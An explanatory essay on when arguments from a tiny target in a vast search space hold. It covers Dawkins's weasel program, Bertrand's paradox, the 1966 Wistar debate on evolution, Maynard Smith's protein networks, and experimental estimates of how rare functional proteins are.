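# Tiny-target arguments: when a small target in a vast space is hard to hit, and when it is not

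## The argument and the assumption it rests on

A tiny-target argument is an inference that a given process will not reach the wanted outcomes because they make up a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Critics of Darwin have argued this way about working genes, and biophysicists have puzzled over the same arithmetic in protein folding. The argument also appears in debates about neural networks, software that writes software, and advanced AI, where the target is the set of goals that humans could live with. Cryptographers rely on it because a secret key is safe only if nobody can guess it. The argument has failed badly in some of these fields and held up well in others.

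Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. There is a space of possible outcomes (the search space), such as every string of letters of a certain length.
2. A fraction p of that space counts as success.
3. The process gets N trials.
4. If each trial hits the target with probability p, the average wait for a first success is 1/p trials.
5. N is far smaller than 1/p.
6. So the process will almost certainly fail.

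The arithmetic is correct. The chance that all N trials miss is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is approximately Np when Np is small. A million trials at a one-in-a-trillion target give about a one-in-a-million chance of a hit. Keeping track of failures to avoid repeating them barely helps, because it only cuts the average number of trials needed to find a single target by about half, which still leaves an enormous number in a vast space.

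The problem is that the word "if" in step 4 is missing from step 6. To get from step 4 to step 6, the argument needs the further premise that the process resembles blind sampling, meaning that it draws possibilities with equal probability and learns nothing from its failures. People who make the argument often leave this premise out, and it is usually the only part worth disputing.

### One calculation, two uses

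The arithmetic shows that if a process is blind and has too few trials, it will almost certainly fail. Two inferences start from this conditional and run in opposite directions.

One form of the tiny-target argument adds the premise that the process is blind and concludes that it will fail. In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, the mathematician Herbert Wilf and the geneticist Warren Ewens (2010) respond to an argument of this kind, the complaint that evolution has not had enough time. As they reconstruct it, a complex organism needs many improved genes, and getting them all at once is extremely unlikely, so the number of attempts needed is exponential in the number of genes.

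The other inference starts from an observed success and concludes that the process was not blind. Cyrus Levinthal reasoned this way about proteins, which fold in seconds although a random search through their shapes would take far longer than the age of the universe. This inference is much safer because it needs no theory of how the process works, but it only rules out a random search and does not explain how proteins fold.

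The argument also requires that the target be described independently of the result. A random typist is as unlikely to type any particular line of gibberish as an equally long line of Shakespeare, but nobody should infer from the gibberish that the typist had help.

Before a process has run, there is no success to reason from, so the argument can only be used to predict. The prediction can be no stronger than the case for thinking the process is blind.

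### Methinks it is like a weasel

Richard Dawkins gave the standard illustration in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). A monkey types at random on a typewriter with 27 keys, the capital letters and a space bar. The target is Hamlet's line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which is 28 characters long including spaces. Each character has a 1/27 chance of being right, so the whole line has a 1/27^28 chance, and the monkey would need 27^28 attempts on average, or about 1.2 × 10^40. A computer typing a billion lines a second would take about 4 × 10^23 years.

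If the monkey instead keeps every correct character and retypes only the others, each wrong character has a 1 in 27 chance of being corrected in each round. With j characters still wrong, the next correction takes roughly 27/j rounds, so the whole job takes about 27 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/S) rounds, where S is the number wrong at the start. A random first line usually has one character right, which leaves 27 wrong and gives a total of about 105 rounds. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, give this figure, counting 28 keystrokes to a round. That makes fewer than 3,000 keystrokes in all.

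People often confuse the letter-locking program with Dawkins's own, which did not lock any letters. Dawkins's program copied the current line many times with occasional typing errors, picked the copy that most resembled the target, and bred from that one. Three runs reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. These counts can't be compared directly with the 105 rounds, since each generation contained many copies, but both programs reach the target quickly because they build on partial matches.

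Wilf and Ewens worked out the general case for a word of L letters from an alphabet of K symbols. If every round starts from scratch, each round succeeds with probability 1/K^L, so the average wait is K^L rounds. If correct letters are kept from round to round, a given letter is still wrong after r rounds with probability (1 − 1/K)^r, which is close to e^(−r/K). The expected number of wrong letters is L times that. It falls to about one when r reaches K ln L, which is roughly how many rounds the search takes.

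The more exact treatment notes that the search ends when the slowest letter comes right. The probability of finishing within r rounds is (1 − (1 − 1/K)^r)^L, and the mean works out, for long words, at very nearly

(ln L + 0.577) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + 1/2.

For the weasel line this gives 104 rounds. The short form K ln L gives 90, which is somewhat low, but it gets the growth right, and the growth matters more here than the exact value. Doubling the length of the phrase squares the wait for a blind search, from 10^40 to 10^80, but adds about 19 rounds to a search that keeps its correct letters.

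Wilf and Ewens then used numbers meant to be biologically realistic. They took L = 20,000 for the genes in a genome and K = 40, estimating that each gene picks up about 250 new mutations a year across a population and that one mutation in 10,000 is favourable. There are 40^20,000 possible words, or about 10^32,041 (the paper prints the exponent as 34,040, apparently a slip). The leading term of their formula gives about 390 rounds.

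### What the weasel leaves out

None of this is a model of how a species evolves, and 390 rounds is not an estimate of how long any evolutionary change took. The most obvious difference is that the target exists before the search begins and every attempt is scored on how closely it resembles that target. Natural selection has no such target, as Dawkins himself warned, and Bullock, in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, treats this as a drawback of an otherwise effective teaching device. A Freethought Blogs post with the same title as the paper, *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010), identifies two more simplifications. The model locks a good letter in place, which makes the search look too easy, because real selection only makes that letter less likely to change. The model also requires an exact match, which makes the search look too hard, because real proteins tolerate a good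 deal of variation.

The other large gap is that each letter gets its own score, regardless of the rest of the line. Suppose we changed only how finely the feedback divides the problem, so that the monkey learned only when a whole word was right and could keep words but not letters. METHINKS has eight letters, so it alone would take about 27^8 rounds, or 280 billion. That is far fewer than 10^40 but far more than 105.

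People on both sides of the argument about evolution have recognised this. Ewert, Dembski and colleagues, who are critics of Darwinian theory, trace the logarithm in Wilf and Ewens's result to the assumption that beneficial mutations accumulate simultaneously and independently (*Time and Information in Evolution*, 2012). From the other side, *A critique of Chatterjee et al.* (2014), on the biologist Claus Wilke's website, ties the logarithmic search time to a perfectly smooth landscape with a single peak. A landscape is a search space with a score for each point, and it is smooth when neighbouring points have similar scores. When the value of one mutation depends on which others are present, the landscape is more rugged and the search time changes.

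So the weasel program refutes the general claim that no process can reach a small enough target. It does not show that biology, or anything else, supplies the necessary kind of feedback, which would require evidence about the particular process.

### Which possibilities count equally

Step 2 of the argument also depends on an unstated choice of measure, a rule that gives each part of the space a weight. Without a measure, one cannot say that a target fills a fraction p of the space. One such rule is to count every item once. The usual defence of this rule is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour one of them. The principle works well for a die but gives no definite answer for many other things. The classic demonstration is a problem that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889.

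An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle. How likely is a random chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, to be longer than the triangle's sides?

Suppose "at random" means picking two points on the circumference and joining them. If the triangle is turned so that one corner sits on the first point, the chord is longer than a side only when the second point lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the answer is 1/3. "At random" could also mean picking a radius, picking a point along it, and drawing the chord perpendicular to the radius there. The chord is then longer than a side if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2. Or it could mean picking a point anywhere inside the circle and making it the chord's midpoint. The chord is then longer than a side if the point falls in the central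 disk with half the circle's radius. That disk has a quarter of the circle's area, so the answer is 1/4. The points are uniformly distributed in all three cases, but over the circumference in the first, along a radius in the second and over the whole disk in the third.

The difficulty remains when the infinite number of chords is replaced by a finite list, as Churchill and Williams (2026) show in *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*. They arrange a finite set of chords evenly and choose one with equal probability. Joining every pair of 100 equally spaced points on the circle gives 4,950 chords, of which 1,650, exactly a third, are long. Another list comes from drawing 100 equally spaced radii, marking 99 equally spaced points on each, and taking the chords with those midpoints. It has 9,900 chords, of which 4,900, just under half, are long. As the sets grow, the two proportions approach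 1/3 and 1/2. Every chord on a given list has the same chance, so the disagreement is about which chords belong on the list.

Indifference settles very little, according to *The Principles of Probability* (Swanson 2024), which states the principle formally in logic. Applied to the chord, the principle requires only that turning the circle make no difference. Swanson proves that any answer from 0 to 1 meets this requirement.

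One proposed solution to Bertrand's paradox is to average over all the possible ways of drawing a chord. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel objected in a 2024 book that this average needs a measure over ways of drawing, so the paradox recurs in the choice of that measure. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, replies that there is no regress once we fix what counts as equal size, because every averaging scheme that treats equal-sized pieces alike gives the same result. But the same paper proves that indifference cannot supply the missing notion of size.

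No probability measure on a finite interval stays the same however one cuts up the interval, stretches or squeezes the pieces, and puts them back. Shuffling pieces of equal length already forces the measure to be uniform. But squeezing the left half of the interval into its first quarter, and stretching the right half to fill the rest, puts half of the probability on a quarter of the length, so the measure is no longer uniform.

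Sassoli de Bianchi takes the missing ingredient from physics. A long stick thrown across the circle gives 1/2, two pebbles tossed onto the circumference give 1/3, and one pebble landing inside the disk to mark the midpoint gives 1/4. Sassoli de Bianchi thinks it is largely a matter of taste whether this solves the paradox or shows that Bertrand asked an incomplete question. Either way, someone who claims that success fills one part in 10^50 of a space has chosen a measure, and needs a reason to think the process follows that measure, which has to come from the process itself and not from ignorance.

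### Measuring the advantage over blind search

Active information measures, in bits, how much better a process does than blind sampling. William Dembski and Robert Marks introduced it for an argument about where such advantages come from. If blind sampling succeeds with probability p and the actual process succeeds with probability q in the same number of trials, the active information is log2(q/p).

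A lock with ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible settings. If only one opens it, a single blind guess succeeds with probability p = 1/1,024. A burglar who knows the correct positions of six switches has only 16 settings left to choose from, so q = 1/16. The ratio q/p is 64, and the active information is 6 bits, one for each switch the burglar knew. A burglar with false information about a switch would do worse than blind guessing, and the active information would be negative.

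On this scale, being certain to hit the weasel line at the first attempt is an advantage of about 133 bits. A typewriter with only the 12 symbols that occur in the line makes the monkey about seven billion times more likely to succeed, an advantage of 33 bits, but the monkey still faces about 10^30 attempts. Keeping the correct letters after each round gives about a 98% chance of success within 200 rounds, compared with 1.7 × 10^−38 for 200 blind attempts, an advantage of some 125 bits. The number of bits measures only the size of an advantage, not its source.

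### Four ways the argument can fail

The target may be larger than claimed. Calculations of this kind often treat the one known solution as the only solution, although nobody has surveyed the rest of the space. If any line with at least 20 of its 28 characters right would do, about 6.6 × 10^17 lines count as success, and the average number of blind attempts needed drops from 10^40 to about 2 × 10^22. That is an enormous reduction, but blind search is still impractical.

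The measure may not be uniform. A process can favour some parts of the space before it has learned anything from its attempts, as typing on the 12-key typewriter does. In machine learning this is called inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning process favour some possibilities over others that fit the evidence equally well. A bias can also favour the wrong parts of the space. A monkey using a typewriter with no W will never produce the line.

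Partial success may bring a reward. This reduced K^L to K ln L, and it can help more than the other two because it removes the exponential. It works only if the rewarded steps are small enough, as the case of whole words showed, and if they lead towards the target. On a rugged landscape, a search that accepts only improvements can climb to a minor peak and stay there.

Finally, the target may be connected to the starting point. Blind sampling picks a new random point on every trial, while many real processes start at a particular point and move in small steps. Even in a vast space, any two points may be only a few steps apart. There are 10^40 possible lines, but no line is more than 28 single-character changes from any other. A typist who has reached METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEP has 728 possible single-character changes, one of which produces the target. Dawkins made the same point with a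 second program, which draws branching figures called biomorphs from nine numerical genes. Neighbouring figures differ by one mutation, and, as the London Review of Books' review of *The Blind Watchmaker* explains, a series of such steps leads from any biomorph to any other. This matters even if progress along the route isn't rewarded, so long as each stage is viable. Every figure in the biomorph program is viable, but a living lineage has to survive and reproduce at each step. Whether a viable route exists between two proteins or two body plans has to be determined by experiment.

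## Evolution: the mathematicians' challenge of 1966 and the replies

The best-known clash over the tiny-target argument in biology took place at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia on 25 and 26 April 1966. It grew out of two picnics in Geneva the summer before, where four mathematically minded guests explained their doubts about Darwin to the biologists Hilary Koprowski and Martin Kaplan. After hours of heated debate, Koprowski and Kaplan proposed a meeting with more biologists. Moorhead and Kaplan (1967) published the papers and discussions as *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution*. Neo-Darwinism is the theory that evolution works mainly by natural selection acting on random genetic variation.

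### Eden's proteins

Murray Eden, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, began with proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so there are 20^250 possible chains of 250 amino acids, or about 10^325.

Eden then estimated how many protein molecules had ever existed, using assumptions that were nearly all generous. Eden assumed that living cells cover the whole Earth to a depth of one centimetre, that protein makes up 30% of them, and that each protein molecule survives for one second before another replaces it. Eden also assumed that life has lasted 10 billion years, more than twice the age of the planet. Eden put the total at 10^52. (These assumptions give about 10^55, the figure in the paper Eden had circulated beforehand, but a factor of a thousand hardly matters here.) By this count, life has sampled at most one part in 10^273 of the space, and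 that sample included every useful protein that has ever existed.

Eden saw two possible explanations. Useful proteins might be so common that almost any chain does some job, or the space of possible chains might contain strong regularities that lead from one useful protein to the next. He doubted the first because known proteins contain similar mixtures of amino acids, and he would have expected much more variety if nearly any chain worked.

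Eden accepted that evolution had happened. Like Levinthal, he concluded from an observed success that the search could not have been blind. The dispute was over whether mutation and selection already guided it. Eden thought they did not, and expected that an adequate theory would need new natural laws. His picture of mutation also relied on the principle of indifference, since he treated every elementary change as equally probable because nobody could predict the real distribution.

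The geneticist Sewall Wright, a founder of the mathematical theory of natural selection, replied in writing by comparing selection to the game of twenty questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object from about a million. Five are enough to identify one of 20 amino acids, so 1,250 would identify every amino acid in a chain of 250. Wright admitted that the analogy was imperfect but thought it far closer to natural selection than random typing was. It has the same weakness as the letter-locking monkey, since it assumes that each position gets its own answers. Eden agreed that a search need not examine most of the space, but objected that there are few short paths between two proteins and many long ones.

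Eden had worked out one such path. Human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, contains two kinds of chain that probably share an ancestor, and he counted at least 120 mutations between them. With a population of a million and a mutation rate of one in a million, he estimated that the shortest route would take 2.7 million generations, which he found a little large but not implausible. He believed that a real population would wander instead of taking the shortest route, making its path longer by many powers of ten. His argument depended on how much longer, but he had no estimate of this.

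The biochemist George Wald disagreed that there was a problem. He estimated from comparisons between species that one amino acid change became established roughly every 10 million years. At that rate, the 76 amino acid differences between the two chains would take 760 million years to accumulate, or half as long if both chains were changing, and that much time had been available.

Eden's other worked example was no more successful. It concerned the bacterium *E. coli*, in which genes that act one after another in a chemical pathway often sit side by side. Eden multiplied together the chances of the rare events that could bring two such genes together, assuming that no intermediate step helped the cell. He concluded that the bacteria would have to cover the Earth two centimetres deep to produce a single ordered pair in 5 billion years. He warned that such estimates could prove futile if a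 new mechanism were discovered. In the discussion, A. W. Kozinski said that Eden had overlooked a known mechanism, transduction, in which a virus carries genes between bacteria. One donor might pass on perhaps 300 genetic markers at once.

Conway Zirkle joked that the odds against any particular person being born are so enormous that he had to conclude the room was empty except for himself. This works against anyone who is amazed that evolution produced exactly the proteins we have, but it doesn't quite answer Eden, whose target was any useful protein. Alex Fraser gave a better reply. He pointed out that evolution narrows its own search, because once it is under way, each new round starts from a much smaller set of possibilities with much higher probabilities.

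### Ulam's timetable

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, of the Los Alamos laboratory, spoke next and conceded that the random construction of molecules was "not the problem at all". Any serious model had to include selection. He proposed a deliberately crude one and asked whether there had been enough time.

He imagined 10^11 simple organisms that each live for one day. One in 10^10 gets a favourable mutation, so about ten such mutations appear in every generation. Each gives an advantage of one extra descendant per million. An advantage that small takes about a million generations to spread to most of the population, and ten million to reach almost all of it. If something like an eye needs a million improvements one after another, the total comes to 10^13 generations. A billion years has about 3.7 × 10^11 days, so the eye would take about 27 times that long to evolve.

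Ulam thought this result didn't come out so badly, and the shortfall is small next to Eden's 273 powers of ten. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. The zoologist Ernst Mayr objected that the assumed advantage was far too small, since recent work often found advantages of 30%. The time a mutation takes to spread is roughly inversely proportional to its advantage, so even an advantage of 0.1% would cut the total to 10^10 generations, which fits comfortably within the billion years.

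Mayr also asked why the improvements could not all spread at the same time. Ulam thought that extremely unlikely with only ten new ones per generation. This point matters a great deal because Wilf and Ewens let improvements accumulate in parallel, whereas Ulam added a million waits end to end. Ulam's own computer experiments partly supported Mayr. When two parents could pass on different improvements to the same offspring, the number of generations needed fell to perhaps the square root of the number needed without sexual reproduction.

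Peter Medawar, who chaired the meeting, and the geneticist C. H. Waddington complained that Ulam had reasoned backwards. Eyes have evolved, they argued, so a model that allows too little time for them to evolve must be mistaken. This inference is fair, but it does not identify the model's faulty assumption, and it does not answer someone who accepts that eyes evolved but doubts that selection was responsible. Mayr's objections were more useful because he named particular numbers that experiments could check.

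### From WORD to GENE

Three years later the plant physiologist Frank Salisbury brought the argument to a much larger audience with *Natural Selection and the Complexity of the Gene* (1969), a short article in *Nature* that cited the Wistar volume. Like Eden, he calculated that possible proteins outnumber all the proteins that could ever have existed. He concluded that if every gene is as unique as it appears, mutation has practically no chance of producing a useful one, and selection has nothing to act on.

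Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, replied with a word game. The player has to turn one word into another by changing a single letter at a time, and every intermediate must also be a word:

WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

The words stand for working proteins and the letters for amino acids. Each step has to produce a working protein because selection usually removes a broken one before a second mutation can repair it. Whether someone at WORD can take a step depends on whether any of the 100 strings one letter away is a word, not on the total number of four-letter strings, which is 26^4, or 456,976.

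John Maynard Smith, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Sussex, had already turned this into a formula in a short 1962 essay. In the later version, N is the number of proteins one step away from a working protein, and f is the fraction of them that are at least as good in some environment. A working protein therefore has fN working neighbours on average. If fN is less than 1, chains of working proteins soon run out, leaving small, isolated groups in the space. If fN is greater than 1, each protein reached tends to lead to more than one other, and a connected network can extend across the space.

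A protein of 50 amino acids can change at any of 50 positions to any of 19 alternatives, so N, the number of neighbours, is 950. A network is possible if more than one neighbour in 950 works. The criterion does not include the size of the space, which is 20^50, or about 10^65, sequences. For Eden's chains of 250, N is 4,750 and the required fraction falls to one in 4,750, although the space is 10^260 times larger. Longer proteins have more neighbours, so the criterion gets easier to meet as the space grows.

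The genetic code makes it somewhat harder, because a single change in the DNA can turn an amino acid into only some of the others. Maynard Smith allowed for this in his 1962 essay, *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution*, by cutting N for the 50-unit protein to between 250 and 500. The required fraction then rises to between one in 500 and one in 250.

The essay defined f differently, as the fraction of all sequences that work. That would be demanding, since one random chain in a few hundred would have to be useful. By 1970 Maynard Smith was counting only the neighbours of a protein that already works, and he thought the fraction for the whole space was probably much lower. Neither version depends on the size of the space, but the second is better because it doesn't depend on the target fraction p either. Working proteins can be as rare as Salisbury feared, as long as they are clustered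 together.

An editor's note to the essay gave a formula for the fraction u of working proteins that evolution would miss because they are cut off from the main network. If working proteins are scattered at random, u = e^(−(1−u)fN). Just past the threshold, at fN = 1.1, about 82% are still cut off. The fraction falls to about 20% at fN = 2 and about 6% at fN = 3.

An fN above 1 makes a large network possible but does not guarantee one, because the links can be bunched within small islands. The essay gives ALLY, ABLY, ABLE and AXLE as an island in the word game. The two words at the ends of that chain have one neighbour each and the two in the middle have two, so the average is 1.5, yet no other words can be reached from the island.

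Maynard Smith assumed that evolution had happened by natural selection and chance drift, and worked out how large f must then be, rather than measuring it. For a chain of 100 amino acids, the genetic code reduces N from 1,900 to about 1,000, so more than one in 1,000 single changes should leave a protein that works. This prediction could have turned out false. At the Wistar meeting, Wald had said that he struggled to find even one amino acid change in haemoglobin that did not seriously affect its function. By 1970, as Maynard Smith noted, evidence had built up that many substitutions make little or no difference.

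Maynard Smith agreed with Salisbury on one point, that natural selection could not work if genes were completely unique, and concluded that they cannot be. He also set the origin of life aside as a separate problem. His word game starts with an existing word, and the origin of that first word still has to be explained.

The astronomer Fred Hoyle gave the argument its most popular form in the early 1980s, when he compared the chance appearance of higher forms of life to a tornado sweeping through a junkyard and assembling a Boeing 747. The tornado gets one attempt, keeps nothing from partial successes, and has to produce one particular aircraft. The comparison might be relevant to a theory in which the first cell came together in a single accident, but it is irrelevant to a process that starts from a working organism and changes it slightly.

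### When a route exists but takes too long

The existence of a route through Maynard Smith's network doesn't determine how long a population takes to find its way along it. At the Wistar meeting, William Bossert of Harvard had described a simulation in which a population stalled even though the landscape had only one peak. His simulated organisms had two traits, and fitness was highest when the traits had the values 4 and 5. The peak was a long, narrow ridge. An asexual population climbed to the edge of the ridge in about ten generations, reaching trait values of 6 and 3, and made no further progress in the next 1,000. From there nearly every change reduced fitness, and only a coordinated change in both traits increased it.

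The problem gets worse with more traits. Bossert estimated that on a comparable ridge with ten traits, fewer than one direction in 1,000 would lead upwards. Sexual reproduction alone did not end the stagnation, but the stagnation disappeared when he spread several populations over different environments and let them migrate.

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues made the most serious modern version of the time argument in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014). They asked how the wait for a new function depends on the length of the gene that encodes it. In their basic model, the target is a broad peak made up of every sequence within a certain number of changes of an ideal one. Outside the peak the fitness landscape is flat, so selection gives no guidance and the population drifts.

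They proved that the expected wait grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, unless the peak is so broad that a typical random sequence is already at its edge. This is because drift pushes a population away from the target. Take a gene of 1,000 DNA letters with only 10 wrong. The probability that a random mutation hits one of those 10 positions and changes it to the right one of three alternative letters is 1 in 300. The probability that it spoils a correct letter is 99 in 100, so a step away from the target is about 300 times as likely as a step towards it. The two are equally likely only when three-quarters of the letters are wrong, as in a typical random sequence.

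Several obvious remedies fail. Running many searches in parallel doesn't help if they all start far from the target, unless the number of searches is exponential. Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length. Scattering many targets at random through the space can still leave an exponential wait.

This also shows that meeting the fN criterion does not guarantee a fast search. On a flat landscape, every neighbour is as good as the sequence it came from, so f is 1 and the network is as well connected as it can be, but the search still takes exponentially long.

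Chatterjee and colleagues propose a way out, which they call the regeneration process. Gene duplication keeps producing copies of a sequence that is only a few mutations from the target, and this small number does not grow with the length of the gene. For a gene of 1,000 letters that needs two particular changes, about one copy in 4.5 million will get both with its first two mutations. Doubling the gene's length multiplies that figure by four, but squares the number of possible sequences. The process needs both the close starting point and the steady supply of copies, because any single copy will probably drift away from the target and be lost. The proposal fits biologists' existing view that many new genes arise as modified duplicates of old ones.

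*A critique of Chatterjee et al.* accepts the mathematics but treats whether real genes face such wide, flat valleys as an empirical question. It cites laboratory experiments and computer simulations in which evolution produced sophisticated new functions. Unlike Eden and Salisbury, though, Chatterjee and colleagues made the assumption that the search is blind an explicit part of their model, so others can dispute it.

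The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev found a different obstacle, which appears even when a beneficial mutation is available at every step. Biologists commonly assume that a population will soon reach a local peak, where no single mutation is an improvement, even if there are higher peaks elsewhere. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, showed that this can fail in the NK model, a standard model of rugged landscapes in which the effect of each gene depends on K others. With K as low as 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. If a standard assumption of complexity theory is correct, no evolutionary process can quickly find a local peak on all such landscapes.

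Uphill climbing can be slow even on a landscape that isn't rugged. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) discusses "semismooth" landscapes, where climbing always reaches the only peak but may take far too long. On a fully smooth landscape, where the best version of each gene doesn't depend on the other genes, no climb takes more steps than there are genes.

Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, looked for the simplest pattern of interactions that can cause this problem. They built a chain of modules, each with eight two-way switches, which can be thought of as genes with two variants. Switches interact only within their own module and with neighboring modules, yet from one specified starting point every uphill path is exponentially long in the number of modules. If the interactions instead form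 a tree, which has no closed loops, a climb among n switches takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps.

These are worst cases that mathematicians built deliberately, with a carefully chosen starting point. They offer little support to Eden or Salisbury, since a population on such a landscape keeps improving with every step, even though the summit is too far away to reach. If the total gain in fitness is limited, most steps on such a long climb must be tiny, and in a finite population chance outweighs very small advantages.

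Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, uses hard landscapes to explain how evolution can continue indefinitely in a finite space. His candidates for such landscapes range from single genes to complex organisms that learn or cooperate, but how common these landscapes are in nature remains an open empirical question.

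## How rare working proteins are

Eden and Salisbury could calculate how many proteins were possible, but neither had measured what fraction of them work. Biologists have since tried to measure it, and people arguing about evolution often cite two of their results. An experiment from 2001 gave about 1 in 10^11, and one from 2004 gave about 1 in 10^77. Miller (2025) estimates in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* that at most about 10^38 distinct genes could have existed in the Earth's history. With that many trials, blind sampling would find working proteins many times if the 2001 figure is right, and almost certainly never if the 2004 figure is right.

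### Random proteins that bind ATP

Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made 6 × 10^12 proteins, each containing 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that would stick to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. A few molecules of an unknown protein are very hard to identify and impossible to copy directly, so Keefe and Szostak attached each protein to the messenger RNA that encoded it. They passed the mixture over a column carrying ATP, kept whatever stuck, copied its RNA, made new proteins from the copies and repeated the process.

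*Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports that 6.2% of the mixture bound to the column after eight rounds. The binders fell into four families, unrelated to each other or to any known protein. Further rounds with added mutations raised the share to 34%. The best of the resulting proteins bound ATP at least a thousand times more strongly than it bound similar molecules.

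Four hits in 6 × 10^12 is one in 1.5 × 10^12, and Miller gives the result as 1 in 10^12. Keefe and Szostak estimated 1 in 10^11, which would be right if the procedure recovered only about one working protein in fifteen. At 1 in 10^11, new binding proteins should be easy to find. *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), an essay on the Panda's Thumb blog, notes that 1,000 litres of pond water contain about 10^12 bacteria. If each of them produced one random protein over several thousand generations, about ten of those proteins would bind ATP.

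Brem questioned the estimate because the proteins from the first eight rounds seemed to use their attached RNA to help hold ATP. Without RNA, 10^11 random proteins might not include a single binder. Keefe and Szostak showed that eight of their final proteins bound ATP without RNA, but those proteins had been through extra rounds of mutation and selection.

Another doubt was whether these were proper folded proteins. Chaput and Szostak report in *Evolutionary optimization of a nonbiological ATP binding protein for improved folding stability* that one of them dissolved too poorly for them to study its physical properties, so they set out to evolve a more stable version. Researchers later crystallised one of the binders, according to the review *The Legend of ATP*. *Modern and prebiotic amino acids support distinct structural profiles in proteins* reports that between 20% and 50% of a random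 library was soluble, so poor solubility is far from universal among random proteins.

### Scrambling an enzyme ten amino acids at a time

Douglas Axe took the opposite approach, starting with a working protein and measuring how much change it could tolerate. He studied a section of TEM-1 β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria by breaking down penicillin and related antibiotics. The section has 153 amino acids and folds as a unit.

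The natural enzyme is more stable than it needs to be, so it can tolerate many changes without visible harm. Axe wanted to know what a barely working enzyme requires, so he first made a weakened version that differed from the natural one at 22% of the positions. It protected bacteria from a low dose of ampicillin at 25 °C but failed at higher temperatures.

He then picked four clusters of ten amino acids in separate parts of the structure and replaced each cluster with random alternatives, roughly preserving the pattern of water-repelling and water-attracting amino acids. He put the variants into bacteria and counted the colonies that grew on ampicillin. In two of the clusters, about 3 variants in 10,000 still worked. In a third, 1 in 100,000 did. In the fourth, none did, so the working fraction was probably below 2 in 100,000.

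If 3 in 10,000 variants survive when ten positions change, each position contributes a factor of about 0.44, since 0.44^10 is roughly 0.0003. The average factor over the four clusters was 0.38. Axe applied this average to all 153 positions, which gives 0.38^153, or about 1 in 10^64.

That figure applies only to sequences that already have the right water-repelling pattern. Axe estimated that 1 sequence in 10^33 has that pattern, so the Panda's Thumb essay puts the fraction of all chains that form this fold and work at 1 in 10^97. The better-known figure of 1 in 10^77 is less extreme because it allows for other patterns and other folds that could do the same job.

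The extrapolation is very sensitive to the average, which Axe measured at only 40 of the 153 positions. If the true average were 0.5 instead of 0.38, the estimate would change from 1 in 10^64 to 1 in 10^46.

The essay's main criticism concerns Axe's use of a weakened enzyme. It pictures function as a hill rising from a plain of useless sequences. By weakening the enzyme, Axe deliberately made a small, steep hill, and the width of that hill tells us little about the width of a natural enzyme's hill. A later forum post by the same writer, *Did Douglas Axe Disprove Evolution?*, complains that Axe's reply to critics avoided this point. Axe chose a weak enzyme because a newly evolved one would presumably be weak too.

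Miller, who works at the Biologic Institute, where Axe also worked, defends the low estimate. He argues that a natural enzyme's spare stability hides the damage that mutations do. In experiments on β-lactamase, once this reserve was gone, the enzyme tolerated only about a third of further changes. Raising 1/3 to the power of 150 gives about 1 in 10^72, close to Axe's figure. But this calculation takes a rate measured near one natural enzyme and multiplies it across the whole chain, which is the step that needs defending. Nobody has sampled β-lactamases that differ from the natural one at most positions and were built without regard to it.

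### What counts as working

Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from protein length. If 150 positions contribute equally to a fraction of 1 in 10^77, 80 positions would give 1 in 10^41. Adjusted this way, Axe's figure is still 30 powers of ten smaller than Keefe and Szostak's.

Much of the remainder probably comes from the experiments' different criteria for success. Keefe and Szostak accepted any protein that bound ATP, whatever its shape. Axe required a protein to break a particular chemical bond well enough to keep a bacterium alive, and his estimate covers only proteins that do this with a sizable fold.

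Estimates also vary widely among proteins of the same length, as these figures from the Panda's Thumb essay and Miller show. The last two come from a computer model by Tian and Best.

| Protein | Amino acids | What counts as success | Estimated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random library | 80 | Binding ATP | 1 in 10^11 |
| Chorismate mutase | 93 | Working as this enzyme | 1 in 10^24 |
| Lambda repressor | 92 | Working as this gene switch | 1 in 10^63 |
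| Titin I27 | 89 | Folding into this structure | 1 in 10^38 |
| IM7 | 87 | Folding into this structure | 1 in 10^86 |

The fraction of proteins that work therefore depends on which job the protein must do, how well it must do it, and whether a different structure would be acceptable. Anyone who quotes a figure has to state these conditions.

Miller accepts the high frequencies for simple jobs such as binding but thinks they are irrelevant to demanding enzymes, which no random library has ever produced. The distinction is reasonable, but the failure of a library of 10^12 proteins to produce such an enzyme only suggests that they are rarer than about 1 in 10^12. That result is consistent with a frequency of 1 in 10^15 or 1 in 10^77.

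### Random genes in living bacteria

The standard in evolution is looser than either of these, because selection favours anything that helps an organism in its present circumstances. Frumkin, Vassallo and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries*, applied such a standard when they gave *E. coli* bacteria random genes of 150 DNA letters and exposed them to T4, a virus that kills them. They then moved the survivors' random genes into fresh bacteria and exposed those to the virus too, to exclude cases where a mutation elsewhere in the bacterium had saved it.

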